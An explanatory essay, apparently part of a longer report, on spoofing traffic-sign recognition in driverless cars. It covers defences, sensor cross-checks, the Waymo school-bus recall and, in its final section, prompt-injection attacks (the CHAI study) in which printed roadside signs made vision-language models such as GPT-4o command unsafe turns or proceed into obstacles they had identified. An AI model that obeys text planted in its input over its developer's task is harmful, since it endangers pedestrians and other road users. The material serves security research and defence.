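The team did not try appearing attacks on these cars, so the 6.67 percent success rate does not measure how easily someone could add a false sign. The team also measured the result as a symbol on a display, and no car had to stop or change its speed in response to a sign it had read.

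Appearing attacks did far better on the two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, where the 97 percent success rate is also based on what the display showed. The researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory after each run so that one success could not count several times. They also argue that memory could raise the success rate of their false stop sign to 100 percent at night, when a detector recognised it in only 47.8 percent of pictures. They infer this from the earlier work, because neither car was tested with the false stop sign.

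### How sure should a car be before it obeys?

Memory prolongs whatever the car accepts, so the rule for accepting a sign matters more. A car can make two mistakes here: it can obey a sign that is false, or it can ignore one that is real. Let p be the probability that the sign is genuine, given all the evidence the car has. Obeying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false action, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The two are equal at the threshold p*:

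p* = cost of a false action / (cost of a false action + cost of a miss)

The car should obey the sign when p is above p* and ignore it when p is below p*. This assumes that a correct decision carries no penalty, which is close enough for an illustration. The penalties below are invented, in arbitrary units, and apply to a stop sign on a road with traffic behind the car.

| What the car does | Cost of a false action | Cost of a miss | p* |
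|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the driver | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Brakes, with a driver watching | 400 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Brakes, with nobody watching | 500 | 1,000 | 0.33 |

A false chime is a nuisance, but a missed warning is occasionally serious, so a warning system should sound even when there is only a 5 percent chance that the sign is there. If the camera finds something with a 20 percent chance of being a stop sign, the system should warn the driver, because the expected harm is 0.8 from warning and 4 from staying silent. A car with nobody watching should not brake for the same object, because the expected harm is 400 from braking and 200 from driving on. If a maker connected the warning system's output to the brakes without changing the threshold, the car would stop for almost anything red, because a 5 percent chance of a stop sign would be enough to trigger braking.

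Removing the driver makes a car easier to spoof, because the car then has to obey signs that it could otherwise safely leave to the driver. A watching driver usually notices a real stop sign that the car has missed, which limits the harm from a miss and justifies a high threshold for automatic braking. In the table, a miss does five times as much harm when nobody is watching, and the threshold p* falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

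Raising the threshold always has a price in missed signs. Imagine 1,000 genuine stop signs and 1,000 objects that resemble them:

| Threshold | Genuine signs missed | False signs obeyed | Total cost with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 200 | 105,000 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 60 | 50,000 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 10 | 105,000 |

With these invented counts, a threshold of 0.90 prevents 50 more false stops than a threshold of 0.33 but misses 80 more stop signs. Overall, its errors are as harmful as those of the threshold meant for warnings.

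Requiring more pictures to agree has a similar drawback, because the car travels further before it accepts a sign. At 20 pictures a second, a car travelling at 30 mph covers 0.67 metres between pictures. It travels less than three metres if it needs four agreeing pictures in a row, but more than 13 if it needs 20. In the second case, it accepts a sign first detectable at 30 metres when it is about 17 metres away. Hard braking from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, which leaves little margin if the sign is dirty or partly hidden.

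The right threshold also depends on the sign. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts a 20 limit misread as 70, which might make a car speed, with a school crossing misread as a cycle crossing, which still calls for caution. A cautious designer could require strong evidence before the car speeds up and much less before it slows down gently.

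These thresholds work only if p is an accurate probability. A detector's confidence score isn't one, because it measures how closely an image resembles the signs in the training data. The false signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* came from software that favours images with high confidence scores, but only 21 percent of people surveyed took them for real signs. Raising the score threshold will stop many accidental errors, but an attacker can design signs that exceed it. To lower p for a convincing spoof, the car needs other evidence, such as a map.

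### From a misread sign to a broken traffic rule

A wrong symbol or a high score in a single picture does not establish what a car would do. Researchers can find out with a closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions move the car, which changes what its camera detects next. In an open-loop test, they compare the software's planned path with a human expert's, but the car never follows it. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot reveal traffic violations, which is partly why it provides a set of simulated tests for individual sign rules.

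Several of the researchers who later tested the four cars had already studied whether hiding a stop sign leads to a violation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. They fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and drove it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

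The published attacks caused no violations in these runs, although the most effective had hidden the sign in 71.2 percent of pictures. They mostly hid it at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and with one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of pictures taken from 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker therefore registered the sign in time for the car to stop, and hiding it after that made no difference.

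The team then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and in some settings the car ran the stop sign every time. The earlier finding of zero violations therefore applied only to those particular attacks and did not show that the car was safe.

Whether an attack caused violations also depended on how hard the car braked. With a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², one of the original attacks still caused no violations at 35 mph. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign appears smaller and is easier to hide.

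The memory formulas, SysHA and SysAA, also leave out braking distance. They count every chance to memorise the sign until the car passes it, which suits a display. But a car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres cannot stop in time from 30 mph. If only the first 15 of the 30 metres count, the earlier example has 2.2 segments instead of 4.5. The chance of adding a sign in time for a full stop falls from 63 to 39 percent, and the chance of hiding one rises from 0.07 to 2.7 percent. Memory still favours the appearing attack, but by less than the display results imply.

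Speed mattered in a later simulation too. *AdROD* (2026) tested a car approaching a stop sign with an adversarial patch and recorded whether the car stopped before the line, stopped on or slightly past it, or missed the sign. Without a defence, the results depended mainly on the car's speed and much less on how many camera frames it processed each second. One version of the proposed defence could start working only after tracking the sign, and at high speed there were too few frames to do that.

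Early detection also mattered in simulations of false stop signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the new false sign stopped the simulated car in all ten runs, while three sets of older images never did. The researchers attribute the difference to detection range. On a real road, a detector recognised one of the older images only from about 15 metres away, but the new one from as far as 30.

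In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians beside a junction. A single pedestrian never caused the car to stop, and neither did two who stood still, each wearing half the picture. When the two walked at the car's speed, so that the pattern stayed in view, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

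The researchers conclude that a false sign must persist to affect the car. However, the control runs weaken the case that the hidden pattern caused the stops. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower stopped the car three times in ten, and two with ordinary shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between the plain flower's three stops and the hidden pattern's five. The car's software was also prone to reporting stop signs at that junction, since it reported several even when no pedestrians were there.

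Persistence mattered in this experiment because the software seems to have slowed the car a little with each repeated detection. A car with spatial memorisation might need to detect the pattern only once. Such research software could therefore understate the danger of false signs to a commercial car that stores signs and acts on them. The choice of software is another limitation. Out of 27 driving programs, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only one that stopped properly for genuine stop signs. A program that ignores real stop signs will also ignore false ones, so its resistance does not show that it can tell them apart.

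Other parts of the software can prevent a mistake from affecting how the car drives. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three driving programs by placing printed patterns on a simulated road, not on signs. They had full knowledge of the programs' image-reading models. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patterns designed to steer it out of its lane misled the models in two of them, but the cars stayed on course.

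In one of these programs, a rule compared the planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and corrected the direction if it was too far off. When Wong and colleagues switched the rule off, the attack worked. The other program stayed on course even without its rule, probably because of how its controller turned the planned path into steering. The route showed which way both cars should go, but it had no information that could show a stop was unnecessary.

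## What can replace the driver's cross-check

A driver who doubts a road sign can check it against what they see independently of the camera, what they know about the context and what seems plausible.

A driverless car needs a substitute for the driver's cross-check, and the substitute helps only if the spoof that deceived the camera does not also deceive it. Suppose the camera accepts a share a of spoofed signs, and the check lets through a share k of those. The car then acts on a × k of the spoofed signs. If a driver would have corrected 95 percent of the camera's mistakes, the check must keep k at 0.05 or below to make up for the loss of the driver. A second camera of the same type, running the same software, would accept nearly all the spoofs that the first accepted, so k would be close to 1.

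Every check also wrongly rejects some share of genuine signs. A check that rejected all signs would stop every spoof, but it would also make the car ignore real stop signs.

### What a map can expose

If surveyors mapped a street before the forger arrived, tape on a sign does not change the stored limit. The map is therefore a good independent source, but the car still needs a rule for conflicts. A cautious rule is to follow whichever source demands more care:

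| What happened | Camera | Map | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a 30 sign to read 80 | 80 | 30 | Keep to 30 | Spoof fails |
| Someone stole a stop sign | Nothing | Stop | Stop | Theft has no effect |
| Road workers put up a temporary 50 sign | 50 | 100 | Slow to 50 | Correct |
| A forger put up the same 50 sign | 50 | 100 | Slow to 50 | Spoof works |
| Police put a stop sign at a junction with broken lights | Stop | Nothing | Stop | Correct |
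| A forger put up the same stop sign | Stop | Nothing | Stop | Spoof works |

This rule would have kept the 2016 Teslas at 35 mph if their map had the right limit. Its drawback is modest, since a car that wrongly rejects a higher limit only drives too slowly until the map is updated. But when a sign disagrees with the map, the car cannot tell whether it came from road workers or a forger, because the evidence is the same in both cases. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that detailed maps are expensive to build and update, do not cover every area, and may miss sign changes for unplanned construction or special events.

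A designer might respond by telling the car to ignore any stop sign that is not on the map. An invented example shows why this is usually a bad idea. Suppose cars detect 10,010 stop signs, of which 10,000 are genuine and ten are spoofs. An excellent map lists 9,900 of the genuine ones, and the other 100 are new or temporary. If a sign is missing from the map, the probability that it is genuine is:

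p = 100 / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.91

In the earlier example, a car with nobody watching should brake for a stop sign whenever p is above 0.33, so it should obey the unmapped sign. If there were only one spoof instead of ten, p would be 0.99 and the case for obeying would be stronger. The rarer spoofs are, the more sensible it is for cars to obey unexpected signs, which helps the few people who forge them.

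The car needs evidence about the particular sign, and other traffic can provide some. According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Mobileye's system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other cars, with or without human drivers, did not follow. This method relies on the judgement of human drivers who have already passed the sign. It should work well against a stop sign in an advertisement, because people consistently ignore it.

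Checking a sign against how other drivers respond to it offers less protection for the first cars that pass, or against a projection that lasts half a second. A convincing forgery may seem more credible under this check, because the drivers it deceives will slow down or stop as if it were real. Drivers also ignore genuine signs, especially speed limits.

### Stop signs that move

American school buses carry a stop sign on a folding arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. Road workers and school crossing guards hold stop signs. No map can list in advance where these signs will be, and genuine ones appear where a fixed sign would look wrong. The car has to determine from the situation whether the sign applies to it.

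In autumn 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were passing stopped school buses despite genuine stop arms. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's recall documents on the cause. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. After yielding to a bus, a car could classify itself as being in the way, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed".

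In the cases Waymo described, the car detected the bus and yielded to it, but a rule about considerate driving then overrode a valid order to stop. Waymo wrote that rule for another purpose, but a plausibility check for spoofed signs would carry the same risk, because it would also let the software disregard a sign that does not seem to fit the situation. A stricter check may cause the car to disregard more real stop arms and hand-held signs.

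The defect was also hard to remove. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles and finished the update by 17 November 2025. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine, and that Austin's had continued after the recall. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

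Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It had said earlier that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If so, the recorded violations are a small share of those encounters, although a school district can count only the violations its cameras catch.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, then drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) cites preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The agency also found that five other vehicles had passed the same bus. If a car had used the surrounding traffic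 to check the stop arm, those vehicles would have been evidence for ignoring it.

### What lidar and radar can confirm

Lidar and radar can check whether a solid object is present where the camera has detected one. *SoK* describes two ways of combining sensor data. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the software pairs objects whose outlines overlap enough. In early fusion, the software combines the raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects.

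With late fusion, a stop sign projected onto a hedge would appear in the camera's list of objects but have no matching plate in the lidar's. This mismatch is useful evidence of a phantom, but designers must still decide how the car responds to it. The Tesla Model X that braked for phantoms had radar, yet it braked even though no solid object was there.

Developers have a good case for combining sensors when the car needs to detect obstacles. Mobileye told The Drive that its system in effect takes a majority vote. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them, and if they disagree, the lidar decides. Suppose each sensor is wrong about an obstacle 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two sensors are:

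3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Experimental evidence also supports the approach. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the combined system relied strongly on the lidar's three-dimensional data. This reliance also made attacks on the lidar especially harmful.

None of this carries over to the message on a sign. Lidar and radar provide no useful second reading of a printed limit, so there is no majority to take, and the camera's error rate remains 1 percent. Lidar can confirm that a sign is present, but a forged plate on a pole and a genuine sign with a taped digit are both physically there, so k is 1 for these two spoofs.

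Waymo drew a similar distinction, perhaps unintentionally, when it said during the recall that the sensors that detect and avoid people had remained fully functional while its cars drove past the stopped buses. Those sensors protect a child who steps into the road, but they do not enable the car to recognize that it has to wait.

### Measuring depth with two cameras

A car without lidar can estimate depth with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras a short distance apart. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

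distance = focal length × spacing between cameras / shift

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, and a point shifts by 15 pixels between their images, the point is 20 metres away. But if the surface has identical stripes every five pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 20 pixels and puts the surface 15 metres away, or a shift of 10 pixels and puts it 30 metres away.

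*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes a test in which a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of the car closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary fences can also cause the error, without any attacker.

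The experiment shows that an attacker can also interfere with a depth check that relies on cameras. It did not involve road signs, so it did not test whether a pattern can make a projected sign pass for a solid one. The University of Florida team developed defences that deal with repeated patterns directly, instead of adding more examples to the training data, and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle.

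### False data for two sensors at once

A cross-check between camera and lidar assumes that an attacker cannot deceive both in the same way. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) reported an attack that made a combined camera and lidar system misjudge how far away objects were. The researchers suggested that cars might need to share data with nearby vehicles to get a view from another position.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false car or pedestrian into each of 400 recorded street scenes. They placed it at matching positions in the camera picture and the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead, so that the data from both sensors would match. The perception software accepted the false object in 342 scenes (85.5 percent). It accepted 88 percent of the cars and 83 percent of the pedestrians.

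These results show only how the software responds to false data. Khan and Hasan did not build the equipment needed to spoof both sensors of a moving car within the same fraction of a second. They also took the inserted objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so the software was partly recognising them as it normally would. Measuring how much the matching picture contributed would require a comparison with scenes in which only the lidar data were false.

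The experiment still undermines the assumption that two agreeing sensors must be right. *SoK*, which shares two authors with the experiment, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few had examined the combination of sensors. Someone who wants to spoof a sign hardly needs such an elaborate attack, though, because a printed plate is a physical object that every sensor on the car can detect.

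### GhostBusters: four judgements about a picture

A person recognises a sign projected onto a tree from the picture alone. Nassi and colleagues, who carried out the phantom experiments, tried to give software the same ability. Their system, GhostBusters, examines each sign that the detector has found, using four small neural networks:

- **Context:** Is this a sensible place for a sign? The network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out.
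- **Surface:** Does the sign have a normal surface, or do bricks or leaves show through?
- **Light:** Is the sign unusually bright or unevenly lit?
- **Depth:** As the car moves, does the sign shift against its surroundings as a separate object would?

A fifth network combines the findings and classifies the sign as real or fake. The team trained and tested the system on dashcam pictures of genuine signs at night and of phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. At a setting that rejected no genuine sign in the test, the system caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms. A single network the team trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent.

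The researchers then added GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors. Phantoms had deceived these detectors 81.2 to 99.7 percent of the time without it, and the team reports that this fell to 0.01 percent with it. That is one phantom in 10,000, a rate too low to establish with the 5,108 test images the team describes. If 0.6 percent of phantoms get past the stricter setting, somewhat below 1 percent is a safer estimate. This would still be a very large improvement, and at 1.2 milliseconds per sign the check is fast enough for a moving car.

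The absence of false alarms should also be treated with caution. If half the test images showed genuine signs, zero false alarms in about 2,550 genuine signs would be compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 1 in 850. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day could reject a genuine one every eight or nine days.

GhostBusters learned to recognise projections, and the same four judgements would probably give different results for other signs. The table sets out what one would expect, since the team's test covered only the first kind:

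| Sign | Context | Surface | Light | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected onto a hedge at night | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Doubtful |
| Stop sign in a printed advertisement | Wrong | Doubtful | Normal | Doubtful |
| Forged plate on a pole | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Genuine stop sign in a worker's hand | Doubtful | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Genuine electronic speed limit | Normal | Doubtful | Doubtful | Normal |

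The forged plate would pass all four checks, and it would also fool most drivers. The two genuine signs at the bottom would look more suspicious than the forgery. Training the system on genuine signs like these could reduce false alarms, but it would also make the system more likely to accept signs in odd places, including some spoofs.

### GhostStripe and the defence against it

Guo and colleagues designed a defence against GhostStripe, their version of the attack, which uses light that flickers too fast for people to notice. GhostStripe works because many car cameras record a picture line by line, so each flicker of an LED colours only some of the lines and leaves stripes across the image of the sign. In road tests, the attack made the software misread the sign in up to 94 percent of pictures.

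Their defence, GhostBuster, is meant to recover the message of a real sign, unlike the similarly named GhostBusters, which is meant to reject signs that do not exist. GhostBuster looks for horizontal bands of colour on the sign and, if it finds them, uses a generative network to repaint the sign without them. The repaired picture then goes to the normal classifier.

On pictures from the road, the GhostBusters detector caught 95.9 percent of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of normal pictures. Guo and colleagues had also trained a neural network to detect the stripes. It caught every attack in artificial test images but only 73.8 percent on the road. A detector's success rate can therefore fall sharply when the pictures don't resemble its training data, which is also a reason for caution about GhostBusters.

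Repairing the sign proved harder than detecting the attack. The classifier read 70.8 percent of the repaired signs correctly. If detection and repair are independent, the defence corrects about 68 percent of misread pictures (0.959 × 0.708). The car read the sign correctly in every picture in only 5.8 percent of the test drives, and it misread a fifth or more of the pictures in 47.1 percent of them.

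A car may take 100 pictures of one sign as it approaches. With a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent per picture, 78 percent of genuine signs would set off at least one alarm if errors in different pictures were independent. These alarms do little harm if the car responds by repairing the picture, because the classifier still read every normal sign correctly after an unnecessary repair. They would be intolerable if the car stopped or called for help each time.

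Guo and colleagues suggest that the car should alert the human driver when it detects the attack, and use the repaired sign images only until the driver takes over. In a driverless taxi nobody can take over, so the repaired images would have to be good enough for the car to rely on.

Changes to the camera can prevent some of these attacks. A camera that exposes the whole picture at once would not produce the stripes, though it costs more. *Invisible Reflections*, a 2024 paper on infrared lasers, attacked cameras that lack an infrared filter. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* proposes such filters, along with detection software, against the infrared display attack it presents. A filter blocks infrared light that a driver could not see, which brings the camera's view closer to a person's.

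But the filter does not stop GhostStripe, which uses visible light, and the makers of the infrared display have also built a prototype that works in visible colours. Adding cameras may not help much either. Guo and colleagues note that GhostStripe usually fails against a second camera with different specifications, but that many systems give one camera priority. For example, Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, gives priority to its telephoto camera for traffic lights. In Guo and colleagues' tests, cameras with longer lenses were easier to deceive.

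### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence will try to get round it. Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters against eight attack methods that used full knowledge of its networks. The combined networks held up much better than any single one, with an average accuracy advantage of more than 50 percentage points. This makes sense, because a projected image with the right brightness may still be in the wrong place. A projector also gives the attacker little control over how the wall behind the sign appears as the car moves.

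These tests assume that the attacker keeps projecting signs, but a real attacker can switch to a method the defence was not designed to stop. GhostBusters makes a projection on a hedge much less useful, but an attacker could always use a printed plate, which is cheaper than a drone with a projector. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing GhostBuster as effective mainly against GhostStripe and similar stripes, and not as a universal solution.

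The defences are still worth having because they force attackers to use physical signs. Attackers are then easier to catch, because a sign takes time to install and the police and other drivers can see it.

### Traffic rules with a digital signature

A car has difficulty detecting a well-made fake sign because it judges a rule by the sign's appearance, which can be copied. Road authorities could instead publish their rules as digitally signed records. Each record would contain the limit, the stretch of road and the dates, and the authority would sign it with a secret key. The car would verify the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key could not produce a valid record.

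A signed record is stronger evidence than an ordinary map because it comes from the body that makes the rule. Mapping vehicles record the signs they detect, so they could record a forgery, and Deng and colleagues describe attackers who send false reports to a shared map. A signed record could even distinguish the two identical 50 km/h signs, because only the road workers' limit would have a record.

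This depends on how complete the records are. In the earlier example, 100 genuine stop signs and ten spoofs were missing from the map. Suppose the authorities now publish records for 95 of the 100. That leaves five genuine signs without a record:

p = 5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 0.33

The car breaks even by ignoring an unrecorded stop sign only at this point. With one spoof instead of ten, the authorities would have to record 99.5 percent of new and temporary signs. Permanent limits are the easiest rules to publish, but maps already cover many of them. Publishing rules would help most at roadworks, accidents and special events, where somebody would have to enter the rule by the time the sign goes up.

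Hand-held signs and stop arms would need live signals. A school bus could transmit a signed message whenever its arm is out, but every bus would need a transmitter, and cars should still stop for an extended arm if the transmitter fails. A signature also shows only whose key signed the record. If a clerk enters the wrong limit, or a thief uses a stolen key to sign a false one, every car that relies on the records will accept it, which could affect a whole city instead of one junction.

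### What the driverless crash record can show

Companies that run driverless cars can point to their driving records as evidence that the safeguards work together. Such records are informative about ordinary driving if they include the distance driven. *SoK* cites 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024. That count alone does not show whether the vehicles were safer than human drivers, because it depends on how far they drove, which roads they used, and which crashes companies had to report.

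One crash can illustrate what the sensors contribute. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car, causing minor injuries. According to the company's statement, quoted by Blad, the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison is Waymo's own and NHTSA is investigating the crash, but good sensors should provide quick braking for a person in the road.

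Spoofed signs are a different matter, because a crash rate is an average over the situations that the cars happened to meet:

R = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

Here R is the overall crash rate per mile, q is the share of miles with a spoofed sign, r₀ is the crash rate on normal miles, and r₁ is the crash rate on miles with a spoofed sign. If nobody has attacked the fleet, q is zero and R equals r₀, so the record contains no information about r₁, however many miles the cars have driven.

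A few attacks would hardly change a fleet's crash total. Suppose a fleet can expect 200 ordinary crashes over 100 million miles, and it also meets ten spoofed signs, each with a 20 percent chance of causing a crash. The expected total rises from 200 to 202, but chance alone could easily move the actual count by 14 in either direction. If attackers then shared a working method and the fleet met 10,000 such signs over the same distance, it could expect 2,000 crashes on top of the ordinary 200, with no change in its software.

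A failure can also happen many times without appearing in crash records, as the school-bus violations did. Waymo said at the time of the recall that it knew of no collisions from them, so the crash figures did not reveal the defect. Austin's school district discovered the violations because the buses had cameras that recorded the cars driving past.

To estimate r₁, testers have to show the car spoofed signs and record what it does. If the car never obeyed the spoof in 3,000 independent trials, its maker could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such spoofs succeed. The claim would hold only for the kinds of spoof tested, so the maker would have to run new trials whenever someone invented another kind.

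## When the car reads a sign as language

A conventional sign reader can output only the labels on its list, so a spoofed sign can change only what its label governs, such as the car's speed. A vision-language model has no such list and can read a shop front, a parking notice or a handwritten placard. If the car uses the model's answers to decide how to drive, the words on the placard may influence any manoeuvre the model can choose.

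### From fixed labels to any words in view

Developers have good reasons to want cars that read signs as language. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows a model that answers whether a driver may park in a certain spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday, and for how long. A classifier would need a separate label or rule for every combination of days and hours.

A vision-language model on its own only produces text. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) contrasts it with a vision-language-action model, which also generates the vehicle's movements. In either kind, the model processes the camera image and its developer's instructions together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the output y as:

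y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the image and p is the developer's text, such as "what should the car do next?" The function f_v converts the image and f_t converts the text into the same kind of internal data, and the language model f_l produces an answer from the combination. The formula gives the words in p no more authority than the words on a placard in I.

Attacks that exploit this are called *prompt injection*. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) describes the boundary they cross between the developer's and user's messages, which define the task, and everything the model observes, which should count only as data. A roadside placard is data, but the model may treat it as part of the task.

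### What the CHAI study tested

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Burbano and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested two general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They ran both inside DriveLM, a research program that prompts the model with a series of questions about six photos taken around a car, then prompts it for an action such as braking or turning left.

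The photos came from nuScenes, a public collection recorded by a prototype vehicle on city streets. The team chose scenes in which a wrong action could cause a collision, ran the model eleven times on each unaltered photo, and took the most frequent answer as the correct one. They then digitally inserted a sign into the photos. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

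Software searched for wording and colours that worked across several photos of a scene, because a real attacker would not know exactly which picture the car would take. The attacker could send the model test questions and knew the developer's instructions to it, but had no access to its inner workings.

The team also printed signs for a small robotic car, with a second robot standing in its path. The correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to proceed. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

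| Test | GPT-4o, no added sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no added sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photos used to design the signs | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| New street photos | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often chose the attacker's action even without a sign, so its 54.7 percent attack success rate overstates the signs' effect. If the signs never turned an answer away from the attacker's choice, they switched to that choice about 36 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been different (25.3 / 70.6). For GPT-4o, the figure is about 81 percent (75.6 / 93.8).

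Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher figures to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's reading may also make it easier to command, though two models are too few to establish this. InternVL was not a safer choice, because it gave a wrong answer in almost a third of the photos with no attack.

Another comparison, limited to signs meant to make the car proceed, tested wording and appearance separately. Against GPT-4o, the full method succeeded 84.2 percent of the time. Randomly chosen wording with optimised colours succeeded 58.3 percent of the time. Chosen wording in plain black and white succeeded 66.2 percent of the time, so an ordinary legible sign was often enough. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand the instruction.

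The driving percentages measure the model's answers to photographs rather than whole journeys. Even for the small car, they count the commands the model gave for photos from the car's camera. However, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) also reports that printed signs overrode the car's navigation as it drove through the corridors of a university building. The study's only closed-loop simulation involved a drone. It landed on a debris-strewn roof in 92 percent of runs with a sign and never without one.

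### The model listed the danger and chose it anyway

In one DriveLM example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and GPT-4o chose to brake. With the attacker's sign in the picture, it chose to turn left, which would have endangered the pedestrians. Its answers still identified the pedestrians and vehicles, but gave the traffic signal and road markings as the reasons for the turn.

In a test with the small car, GPT-4o identified the robot ahead and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to proceed because the sign on the robot suggested "it is safe to move forward". In another test, with a genuine stop sign in view, the model first recommended stopping. After the team added its own sign, the model recommended a left turn.

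A phantom or an altered digit makes the car detect something false, so a better camera or detector may help. In these cases, where the car read the sign as language, the model had detected the obstacle and still chose the wrong action, so a second camera confirming that pedestrians were there would have added no new information.

A model's written explanation may not reveal what caused its choice. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined how explanations and planned paths change together in Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, where both researchers work. They altered 1,996 driving clips under eight conditions of noise, fog, darkening and brightening. The explanation changed in 34 percent of cases, and in those cases the planned path shifted an average of 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The size of the shift was practically the same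 whether one word or the whole explanation changed.

A change in the explanation is therefore a useful warning that the path has changed. But the noise could have caused both changes independently, so the result does not prove that the explanation influences the path. None of the eight conditions added text to the scene. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also note that automotive safety standards do not yet cover planners of this kind.

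### From DriveLM to cars on the road

DriveLM is not a production driving system. In CHAI, a general-purpose model answered questions about still photos, and its answer was final. A commercial car would take many more pictures as it approached the sign, and could compare the model's answer with a map, lidar and a separate planner.

Burbano and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for driving and left that to future work. They argue that such training does not by itself remove the weakness, which is reasonable but untested. They justify using off-the-shelf models by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow them, but they cite PX4, autopilot software best known from drones. The 81.8 percent figure is good evidence that written commands can override a general-purpose model's judgement about a street scene, but it is not an estimate of how many driverless cars would obey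 such a command.

Tests with a moving vehicle can give quite different results. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in closed-loop simulation. Some attacks targeted the model's reasoning and others its planned path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, and the newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, was more robust. In some runs, disturbing an already unstable path hid one failure while causing another, so a changed answer does not necessarily lead to a crash.

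### Does the language model advise or drive?

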